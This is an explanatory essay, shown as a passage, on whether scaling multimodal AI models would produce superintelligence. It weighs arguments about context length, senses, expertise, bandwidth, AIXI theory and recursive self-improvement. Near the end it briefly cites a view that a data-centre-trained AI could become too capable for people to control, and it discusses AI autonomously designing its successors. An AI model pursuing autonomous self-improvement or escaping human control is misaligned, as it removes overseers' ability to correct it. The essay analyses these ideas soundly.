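# Would scaling multimodal models lead to superintelligence? The arguments from longer context, more senses, broader expertise and higher bandwidth

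## The claim and the terms it uses

A multimodal model is a single AI model that takes in, and sometimes produces, several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. The leading general-purpose AI systems of 2026 run on such models. Some researchers argue that scaling up multimodal models (building larger ones with more data and computing power) would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. One set of arguments for this view rests on how much information such a model can handle compared with a person. It has four parts, and existing systems already provide an example of each.

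Longer context means working with far more material at once than a person can keep in mind. Anthropic's model *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) accepts up to 1 million tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Google estimates that 100 tokens in its Gemini models equal about 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, 1 million tokens is about 600,000 to 800,000 words, at least as long as *War and Peace*.

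Added modalities are kinds of data beyond the ones people perceive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists AlphaFold 3 among the systems that predict the structures of biological molecules, which people can't see or touch. AlphaFold 3 is a specialized system, but the argument concerns a general model that would train on such data alongside language.

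As an example of broader expertise, the same assessment reports that by late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law. Bandwidth is the rate at which a system takes in, gives out or exchanges information. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, points out that today's language models can take in several books in seconds.

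### How a multimodal model works

A multimodal model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The weights store what the model has learned, and they usually stay fixed once people start using the model.

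A neural network computes with numbers, so every input must first be converted into them. Software splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. For images, developers commonly use a second network, called an encoder, to turn the picture into a series of number lists, and a small connecting network to make these the same length as the lists for text. Sound is converted in a similar way, often starting from a chart of the frequencies present at each moment. The main network then receives the text and image pieces together in one long sequence. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called "attention" to calculate how relevant each part of the sequence is to interpreting the others. This lets the model use part of a photograph, as well as earlier words, to interpret a word in a question.

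The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and different kinds of data fill it at very different rates. Google counts a small image as 258 tokens, sound as 32 tokens a second and video as 263 tokens a second. An hour of sound therefore takes about 115,000 tokens and an hour of video about 950,000. The window that had room for *War and Peace* is nearly full after one hour of video, even though the software samples only one frame a second. So added modalities use up the room that a longer context provides, at least in current designs. Google also offers a mode in which the model loads only the parts of the transcript, picture or sound that it needs for the question. For an hour-long lecture, that can cut the count from roughly 1.08 million tokens to 108,000.

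A model can know something through its weights or through its context. In-context learning means picking up a task from the input alone, without any change to the weights. For example, a user might paste in the grammar of an obscure language, which the model then uses to translate a sentence. The model loses this skill when the conversation ends. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill after deployment, by any mechanism. People learn this way all the time. One point in dispute is how far a very long context can substitute for continual learning.

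Models get their abilities from three sources, and much confusion about "scaling" comes from running them together.

Pretraining comes first and gives the model its broad base of knowledge. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, it usually learns to predict the next token. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, mostly describe this stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces answers, and training changes its weights, as pretraining does, but to strengthen the tendencies that earned a reward. The reward may reflect human ratings or an automatic check on whether a program runs or a calculation is correct.

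Reasoning at the time of use does not change the model's weights. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, while a reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and chose the coffee bean. The steps take up tokens, so a longer context window leaves room for longer reasoning as well as for more books.

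According to the same assessment, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. Newer models also have longer context windows and more modalities, but we can't conclude from their better performance alone that the windows or modalities caused it.

### How high the bar is

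In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters to us. This is the standard definition, and it leaves open whether "humans" means a typical person, the best specialist in each domain, or people working together.

Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. They use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. To make the second definition concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.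 Even 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, so the comparison is with an entire research field or a very large company. The imagined experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because people with better tools might first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

A model could clear only one of the two bars. Suppose it matched a good specialist in every field but surpassed the specialists in none. It would look superintelligent compared with any one person, because nobody is expert in more than a few fields. But it would only equal the best specialist in each field, so on a strict reading of Bostrom's wording it would not qualify. Genewein and colleagues discuss almost exactly this case. They grant that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but place it between AGI and ASI as they define them.

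Each of the four advantages also changes in value when the opponent is a crowd. Broad expertise is a large advantage over an individual but a smaller one over a team that can recruit specialists of every kind. A long context also becomes less of an advantage, because 20,000 people could divide 800,000 words among themselves, 40 words each, and finish reading in seconds. None of them would have the whole text in view, though, so the model would keep its advantage in connecting distant parts of the material. Higher bandwidth directly helps the model meet the demand for a tenfold gain in speed, but the imagined experts are assumed to be well coordinated, which gives them some of the easy communication that real organisations lack and that copies of a model might have.

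I therefore think a "yes" or "no" to the question of superintelligence is not very useful until the speaker says which threshold they mean.

### Where the claim comes from

The argument predates the models it is now about, and several of its four parts appear in Sotala (2012), *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. The paper surveys what a mind running on a computer might do better than a human one, whether programmers designed it or copied it from a human brain (an "upload"). Extra parallel computing power might act as something like a larger working memory, letting a mind weigh more considerations in one decision. Digital minds could communicate at higher bandwidth and pass finished skills to one another. They might also acquire new senses, such as the "codic cortex" proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would perceive two differently written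 programs as the same piece of code, much as human vision perceives a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light. Sotala called the extent to which these advantages could be realised an open question, and argued that most of them depend on digital minds being easy to modify.

In 2013 the philosopher John Danaher discussed the survey in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and named the underlying claim the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". The name is useful because a machine can have many advantages without any of them being decisive, so a list of differences is not enough to make the argument.

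The best-known list came a year later in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that the research group AI Impacts has reprinted. It gives ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. Human working memory holds about four or five chunks of information at a time, and a larger one might let a machine grasp intuitively what people can only work out with effort. Engineers could add "millions of sensors". A billion copies of one program could synchronise their memories every hour, so that each had everything the others had learned. Bostrom also observed that seeing feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, but the brain has none for engineering or business strategy. A mind with such machinery for them would have a large advantage.

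Neither writer had a working system. By 2023 there was one, and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt restated the case as a forecast about "GPT2030", a hypothetical large language model of 2030. It would run in very many copies that shared what they learned. It would also train on network traffic, molecular structures, astronomical images and other data that people have little feel for, and so might form concepts people lack. Steinhardt expected it to be superhuman at coding and mathematics but poor at some things that people find easy, and he did not conclude that it would be superintelligent.

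Genewein and colleagues list six properties: speed of input and output, speed of internal processing, capacity of working memory and memorisation, independence from any particular hardware, perfect copying, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. They chose these six because each grows with more computing power in a way that biological brains cannot match.

The four-part claim partly overlaps with each of these lists. It leaves out raw speed of thought and, except where copies share what they learn, the benefits of copying. It also includes breadth of expertise, which the three general lists do not treat as a separate item. That idea became more persuasive with language models, which learn from text on almost every subject. The evidence has since come to include more striking results than exam scores. Genewein and colleagues mention AI work on a proof about the equations of fluid flow,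 on new uses for existing drugs, on faster matrix multiplication and on translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Several different systems produced these results, however, so they are better evidence of the breadth of AI as a field than of what any one model can combine.

### Three steps in the argument

Every version of the claim, whichever advantage it starts from, has to establish three things.

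1. The model has the advantage. It really can hold, take in, know or exchange more than people can.
2. The advantage improves its thinking. It solves problems that it would otherwise have got wrong or never attempted.
3. The improvements add up to superintelligence, by whichever bar one has chosen.

Greater memory and bandwidth are easy to confuse with greater intelligence. A hard disk stores more than any person remembers and copies it faster than anyone can talk, but nobody considers it intelligent.

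A model's specifications alone don't establish even the first step of the argument. The advertised context window is an upper limit, and the effective context, the length up to which a model still uses the content reliably, is often shorter. Likewise, a model that accepts images may not interpret them well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence runs to December 2025, reports that models often did badly at basic spatial tasks such as counting the objects in a scene.

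Most of the disagreement is about the second step. More input can make a model perform worse. According to the same assessment, accuracy on mathematics problems can fall significantly when someone adds irrelevant information to the question. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, also argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. If so, a machine with plentiful bandwidth might never need to form them. However, added modalities might help well beyond their own domain through cross-modal transfer, an improvement in one modality that comes from training on another, as when a model trained on video gets better at answering written questions about physics.

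Some of the dispute is about what counts as thinking. A model that diagnoses a rare disease because it can read the relevant case report has arguably not reasoned any better than a doctor who lacks the report. But Bostrom's definition is based on cognitive performance, so the better diagnosis counts however the model reached it. A sceptic of the second step needs either to show that the extra information doesn't improve results or to argue for a narrower notion of intelligence that counts only the handling of new problems.

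As for the third step, AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, but Genewein and colleagues don't count either as superintelligent because each excels in a single domain. A model with the four large advantages could similarly have great strengths and a few persistent weaknesses. Whether those weaknesses matter depends on how often the tasks of interest expose them.

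Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Calculations of memory and bandwidth can establish that a gap exists between machines and people, but not whether the gap makes either more intelligent. Controlled tests of long context bear on the first two steps, since they can vary the length of the input while keeping the question the same. Training experiments test the second step most directly, because a researcher can train similar models with and without a modality and compare them. Models of proteins or genomes show what unfamiliar data can add within a domain, and sometimes whether the benefit carries over to other domains. Observations of AI systems at work show improvements that matter in practice, but these systems differ from their predecessors in many ways at once, so it is hard to attribute the improvements to any one advantage. The third step has to be assessed through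 theory and forecasts, since nobody has yet built a system that everyone agrees is superintelligent.

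## Theoretical arguments on whether the advantages add up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a prominent advocate of the view that today's methods might be enough. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that AI would hugely change the world without the human ability to learn on the job. Amodei answered that models already know about far more subjects than he does, and that this breadth alone might eventually make them better at everything. He added that models also learn from whatever is in their context. He said that breadth and learning from context "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a large population of AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners. He did not claim to be certain, and he allowed that there might be gaps.

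The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Training on a broad enough range of data gives a model knowledge and skill in nearly every field, including skill at tasks that never appeared in the data.
2. A model with a long context can pick up the particulars of a job, such as a client's history or a company's code, by reading them.
3. General skill plus knowledge of the particulars is most of what makes an expert good at intellectual work.
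4. More computing power will keep improving both.
5. So scaled-up versions of existing systems would match or beat the best human experts in most fields.

Amodei supports the first premise with the history of language models. OpenAI's early model GPT-1, trained on what he remembers as fan fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor GPT-2 learned from pages across the internet and began to generalise. A model shown a list of house sizes and prices could continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, though it had never seen that exact task. He expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code to many other kinds of work.

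Amodei has since become firmer on the fourth premise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that if the scaling laws hold for only a year or two more, the country of geniuses is likely to follow. But those laws predict only a model's error, and Genewein and colleagues list how lower error turns into new abilities as the main uncertainty about scaling.

Even if the conclusion holds, matching the best specialists would not meet the stricter definitions of superintelligence. Meeting those would take something more, such as great speed, huge numbers of copies, or combinations of knowledge that no group of people could manage.

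### Can reading replace months on the job?

Patel objects to the third premise. He employs video editors, who spend months learning what his audience likes, what he likes and which trade-offs he would make. He asks when a model will be able to learn what they know after six months. For years he had tried to build language-model tools for text-only jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he could not help them improve over time as he could an employee, so he kept hiring people.

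Amodei replied that a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. He said that the model's not having worked at the company for a year was not high on the list of complaints he heard. Patel objected that code is unusual because a codebase is already a written memory of the work, and he wasn't sure how many other jobs have one. Amodei thought Patel had conceded the point, because if reading the code supplies everything an engineer would have learned on the job, then context replaces months of experience in at least one profession.

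People still disagree about how many jobs resemble programming. Video editing may differ from it for two reasons. First, the video of a single three-hour interview would fill a 1-million-token window nearly three times over, even without any earlier episodes. Longer windows would solve that. Second, a transcript of the same interview is only a few tens of thousands of words, which fits easily, but the models still chose mediocre clips, probably because they lacked a sense of Patel's taste. Much of that taste had never been written down, and a longer window doesn't help with information that never enters it.

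Amodei answered that the model could find out by studying the history of edits, reading what viewers post online, and questioning Patel and his staff. To do this, models would need to operate a computer reliably, and he named the lack of that reliability as one of the things holding back their use at the time. They would also need to retain what they learned.

Amodei described in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job, and he equated a million tokens with days of human learning. Patel asked why he thought models could handle the 10 million or 100 million tokens that six months' experience might take, when people report that models get worse at using very long inputs. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train on longer inputs and find room on the chips for the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps while it works.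 He said they should expect some loss of quality if they train on short inputs and then offer long ones.

These replies rest on a comparison between machine and human learning. People inherit a great deal from evolution, learn more over a lifetime, and learn some things in minutes. Amodei places pretraining somewhere between evolution and lifetime learning, which might explain why models need trillions of words while people need far fewer. He places in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. On this view, nothing in a current model corresponds exactly to an editor's first six months. Amodei thought that developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that AI would get most of the way without it.

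Nine months later, Patel (2026) remarked in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but still can't be his video editor. Although this is one employer's experience of one job, it suggests that the third premise can hold for some extremely hard problems and fail for work that many people learn in half a year.

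### Speed, numbers and quality

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom's book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

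With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can, so in principle every difference between minds is a difference in speed. But if the person would need a billion years, it is reasonable in practice to call it a difference in quality.

The four advantages lead to different forms of superintelligence. Higher bandwidth most obviously gives speed, though only in the parts of a task spent reading, writing or talking. If a researcher spends half the week reading, a model that reads instantly but thinks at the same pace would finish the same work in half the time. Higher bandwidth between copies of a model also helps to build a collective.

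A model with broad expertise can do the work of a panel of specialists, and it may also be able to do more. Suppose a field has 1,000 useful techniques, and solving a problem takes the right pair of them. A specialist who knows 50 techniques can try 1,225 pairs. Twenty specialists who divide all the techniques among themselves, with no overlap, can try 24,500 pairs working separately. A model that knows all 1,000 can try 499,500. The specialists would therefore have to talk to each other to reach about 95% of the pairs. If the problem takes three techniques, specialists working separately cover about a quarter of 1% of the combinations. In practice, specialists do talk to each other, and some know more than one field, but this is still probably the best argument that breadth could produce results a team would miss.

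Longer context might also lead to quality, if some problems can't be understood in pieces. Bostrom made a similar argument about larger working memory. But a context window is not quite a working memory, because a model may not be able to combine everything in its context in a single step of thought. Added modalities would give quality if they led to new concepts. Otherwise they are more like a good microscope, which human scientists can also use.

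A collective is the hardest of the three forms to turn into an all-round advantage. In the reading-group guide's example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can probably do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, though there may be an exception when the members bring different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one model don't obviously differ in those ways.

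### What universal AI theory supports

Genewein and colleagues argue more abstractly that there may be no theoretical barrier between today's methods and superintelligence. They rely on universal AI, the mathematical theory of the best possible learning agent. Two of them, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, developed much of that theory.

It starts with a definition of intelligence as success across all tasks that a computer program could describe. A task here is an environment that responds to the agent's actions and pays out rewards. In symbols, the Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

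Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. One with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program for about a millionth.

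AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives higher probability to those that shorter programs can describe. After each observation, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the greatest expected long-run reward, taking into account what it would learn along the way. No other agent does better on average, though a specialist might in a particular environment.

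AIXI has two of the four advantages in unlimited form. It uses its entire history, so its context never runs out, and it treats all input as strings of symbols, so the theory doesn't favour human senses over others. An ideal reasoner like this never expects to do worse when given extra information, because it can ignore anything irrelevant. This gives some support to the idea that more context and more modalities help. But real models fall short of the ideal, since irrelevant details in mathematics questions can mislead them. AIXI's power also comes from the unlimited computation it spends on comparing hypotheses, and an agent with the same history but poor hypotheses would make little use of that history.

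The link to actual language models is compression. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, a well-designed code can store that token in one bit. At a probability of one in a thousand, the code would need about ten bits. In general, a token given probability p takes −log₂ p bits, and the usual pretraining objective is to minimize the total number of bits. Training a model to predict text therefore trains it to compress text, and a good way to compress a long and varied record is to find the rules that generated it. For example, a short program can generate a million digits of pi and takes much less space than a list of them.

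On this basis, Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as a resource-limited approximation of the universal predictor inside AIXI. They cite work suggesting that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. The rest would require explicit planning, and it is still unclear how well reinforcement learning and today's agent software provide it.

The theory has serious limits. AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculations exactly, however long it runs. A clever machine couldn't get round this because, as Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, any intelligent machine is a physical device, and as far as physics can tell, no physical device can compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute given enough time. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but the simple versions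 need explosively growing resources for steady gains. So the theory puts the upper limit far above human ability but doesn't predict how fast real systems will approach it. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

It's also doubtful that success averaged over all computable worlds is the right measure for a machine that has to work in this one. And AIXI is a learning procedure that keeps updating as long as it runs, so it should be compared with a model's whole training method rather than with the finished model, whose weights no longer change. If anything, this gives Patel's view some support, since the ideal agent is a continual learner. Genewein and colleagues call their arguments from the theory neither complete nor conclusive.

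### Four objections

Chess shows why more computing power does not necessarily mean more intelligence. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a brute-force program, which examines every possibility, must look at about 35 times as many positions to see one move further. With a thousand times more computing power, it could see only about two more moves ahead, one for each side. Strong chess programs instead use good heuristics, rules of thumb for judging which moves deserve attention, and search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Genewein and colleagues, who also use the chess example, conclude that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain.

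The same point applies to breadth of expertise. A model that knows 1,000 techniques has 499,500 pairs to choose from, and without a sense of which are promising, it mainly has more pairs to search through. The reply is that training can produce heuristics for choosing among them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, used search to find better moves and then trained its network on the results, so the network guided the next round of search better. Language models may get similar heuristics from the record of what people have tried. This reply works best where a program can check the answer easily, as in games and formal mathematics. Genewein and colleagues also note that with current models, the gains from extra reasoning time level off fairly soon.

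A second difficulty is that a system may be only as good as its weakest necessary skill. For example, a project might have ten steps that all have to succeed. A model has a 99% chance of getting each of nine steps right, but only a 30% chance on the tenth, which is to work out what the client really wants. If the chances are independent, the project succeeds about 27% of the time. Making the model perfect at the nine steps raises the success rate to just 30%, while doubling its chance on the tenth step instead raises it to about 55%. Even enormous improvements in context, knowledge and bandwidth would hardly affect the result if none of them improved the tenth step.

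A similar rule, which engineers call Amdahl's law, limits the gains from speed, as Amodei himself pointed out. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and a model can do 90 days of the work a hundred times faster but can't speed up the other ten. The project now takes 10.9 days. With a model a million times faster, it would still take just over ten. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applies the idea to whole economies, using the Industrial Revolution as an example. More horsepower was only one part of that change, alongside developments in farming, transport, law and finance, and very smart AI might likewise be only one part of a larger change.

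Defenders of the scaling argument can answer that a weakness in one skill matters only for tasks that require that skill. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up profound new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a fair reply about proofs, but it is weaker as a defence of superintelligence, because both Bostrom's definition and the stricter one cover nearly all fields, and a great many of them require skills such as learning on the job. However, strength in one skill can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, detailed notes in a long context may serve many of the purposes of a lasting memory.

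Another objection is that even if a data centre can run a million human-level thinkers, a million average physicists might not equal one Einstein. A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion pointed out that there may be at least a thousand times as many trained composers today as when Vienna trained the greatest of them, yet the world does not have a thousand Mozarts. He thought science had the same problem, in that the scientific community can't absorb most of what its members produce.

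Others in that discussion argued instead that the problems had become harder. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first paper on it described little more than a flake on a surface with a few wires attached, yet led to a Nobel Prize. Some years later, the clearest way to get a publishable result was to stack several flawless layers in exact positions and then destroy the surface underneath. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, a growing group will seem to become less productive even when every member helps. Neither side had evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

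How much more a crowd of AIs can achieve than a single one depends a good deal on whether its members differ. Suppose each copy of a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem. If 1,000 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. But if they all think alike, they may all fail in the same way, and the extra attempts add nothing. Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Genewein and colleagues accept that it isn't known how far near-identical models can complement one another. They still find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. High bandwidth wouldn't make the systems more varied, but it helps their case because an AI leading such an organisation could in effect talk to every member, whereas a human manager needs layers of other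 managers.

Finally, physical processes take time. Cells have to grow, and researchers testing a drug have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Amodei doesn't dispute this. The headline of a column by Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, quotes him as saying that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". In the February interview he pointed out that getting Covid vaccines to everyone took a year and a half, and that the world has had a polio vaccine for 50 years and still hasn't eradicated the disease.

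How much this matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, so having to wait for a cell culture does not count against a machine. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the machine should do in about a year what a huge team of experts would do in ten. If two of those ten years consist of waiting for experiments, faster thinking alone will not get the work done in one. The machine would have to halve the waiting by choosing its experiments better or by replacing some of them with simulations, which is possible in some sciences but not yet in others.

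Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, slow experiments would hold back medicine and materials science but would not prevent the kind of superintelligence that worries people most.

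### Direct and indirect routes

The argument so far has been that longer context, more modalities, broader expertise and higher bandwidth would themselves make a model superintelligent. They could also lead to superintelligence indirectly. The advantages might only make a model good at AI research, and that model might then help design a successor that is superintelligent for other reasons. Bostrom presents a version of this idea in his book. He argues that speed, collective and quality superintelligence are good at different things, but each could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three can achieve the same things.

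In its full form, the indirect route is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that AI had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

Whether such a process speeds up or dies away depends on whether the AI's research speed grows faster than the amount of research each improvement needs. In a simple example, each doubling of an AI's ability also doubles its research speed, and the first doubling takes a year. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third under seven, and an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. If each needs exactly twice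 as much, every doubling takes a year. Nobody expects an endless series in reality, since chips, energy and experiments would run short first, but small differences in how quickly research gets harder have large effects.

Research gets harder over time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they argue that developers could multiply artificial researchers by 18 in little more than a year if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold annually. This argument covers only the thinking that research requires. The researchers would still have to run experiments, and training a large model takes weeks or months however clever its designer is.

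Patel's views show how much the route matters. He still holds that current models lack an important ability to learn, and in February he doubted that AI would bring very large changes without it. By November he expected AI to equal or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he had come to think that AI research suits current models. Much of it consists of well-defined problems with measurable results, where a researcher can make a lot of progress by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks models are already superhuman at making such connections. A system that was good enough at AI research, even if its talents were narrow, could then produce a successor that does learn on the job.

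The learning objection is much stronger against the direct route. An AI researcher, like a programmer, works with code, papers and experimental logs that are already in writing, so a model can read them.

The weakest-skill objection applies differently to the two routes. On the direct route, almost any persistent weakness matters, because superintelligence has to cover nearly every field. On the indirect route, only the skills needed for AI research matter, but one of those may be very hard to acquire. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answered in November, argued that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measurement that a system can't cheat. Patel proposed several such measurements, including how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Genewein and colleagues are less confident.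 They say one thing that might stall self-improvement is the lack of a fast, reliable test of general ability above the human level. They also think it very unlikely that a current model could pass a test much like Patel's second one, because it would lack the necessary concepts.

The need for good heuristics is a difficulty on both routes, though on the indirect route finding better ones is the task itself. The doubt about crowds also has less force on the indirect route, because AI research can make use of thousands of modest experiments run in parallel, as long as there are enough chips. Slow physical experiments are a serious obstacle on the direct route for any bar that includes a time limit. On the indirect route they hardly affect improvements to software, but they do affect the building of chip factories and power stations.

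Informed people still disagree about the indirect route. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

The indirect route doesn't depend on all four advantages. A model can do AI research with text and code alone, so it might design a superintelligent successor without having processed a protein structure or an hour of video. A context long enough to hold a large codebase would help more, as would broad expertise if Patel is right about connecting ideas across fields.

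## Theoretical arguments on senses and concepts

If a model can do AI research with text and code alone, the case for adding images, sound and less familiar data needs another basis. Some theorists hold that a system without senses can't properly think, or at least can't think well about the physical world, which would make added modalities necessary for superintelligence. Others hold that a system with senses people lack would form concepts people don't have, which would make added modalities one way to reach superintelligence.

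### Is thought possible without senses?

Many critics argue that language models don't think because genuine thought requires senses, which the models lack. In AI, the idea goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990. Harnad argued that a word such as "red" has to connect to the experience of seeing red, or it connects only to other words.

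In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) argues against the premise that thought requires senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something similar, a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing, and who is still sure that he exists. Because the floating man has senses that he isn't using, Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no inputs at all, which judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This seems to involve no contradiction. Chalmers holds that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so he looks for such a reason.

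The theories most likely to rule out a pure thinker are those that tie thought to the senses, the body, action or the environment. One of them holds that concepts consist partly of sensory representations. Chalmers accepts this for "red" but finds it much less plausible for "two", and he interprets the psychological evidence on mathematics the same way. He also finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on a body or an environment, but a pure thinker would be ruled out only if all thoughts did. He grants that these quick arguments aren't conclusive.

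A pure thinker would have a limited mental life. It could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. It could suppose that the world contains three quantities related by a certain law, but it would have no idea what the quantities were like. Language would help it a great deal, because a being that read enough sentences about water could think about water if the people who wrote them had encountered water itself. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't stop language models from thinking, not that existing models do think.

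Whether senses improve performance matters more for superintelligence. Chalmers points out that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 did about equally well on law exams and similar tests. He also cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others, who found that a model trained on text about colours arranges colours internally in almost the same way as a multimodal model.

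Chalmers then gives a more general argument. Suppose developers encode all of a multimodal model's images as text and train a text-only model on the result. The two models have the same information. If they are also alike in size and design, and powerful enough to translate easily between the two formats, they should do equally well on questions in words. Chalmers compares this to a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she gains an experience, and she might also be able to answer some questions that used to be too hard for her. But if she were an ideal reasoner, she would have worked out those answers inside the room, so seeing red would at most help her answer faster.

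This argument still leaves room for multimodal training to help. A colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 numbers. At one token per number, writing it out would take about a thousand times as many tokens as the 258 that Google counts for a small image, and four such photographs would overfill a 1-million-token window. A model with an image encoder can therefore learn from pictures that a text-only model could not process in practice. The argument also doesn't rule out gains from data that nobody has put into words. If Chalmers is right, a new modality helps only through the information it brings and the convenience of its format.

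A direct test would train two matched models on the same information, each in a different format, and ask both the same written questions. If the gap in their scores closed as the models grew, that would support Chalmers, but if it persisted, the format would matter in a way he doesn't expect.

### The case for a body

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that combining modalities won't produce general intelligence. He thinks a general system must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, and that such problems can't be reduced entirely to manipulating symbols.

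People who think language models understand the world often cite an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves, then found they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. The network seemed to have built a model of the board from the moves alone. Spiegel replies that a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, whereas we have no reason to think that descriptions determine the state of the physical world. Othello can be played with pen and paper, unlike physical tasks such as sweeping a floor. The network had also learned rules of thumb that fail in some games, such as that square B4 is empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves. He argues that training for prediction favours whatever predicts well and is easiest to learn.

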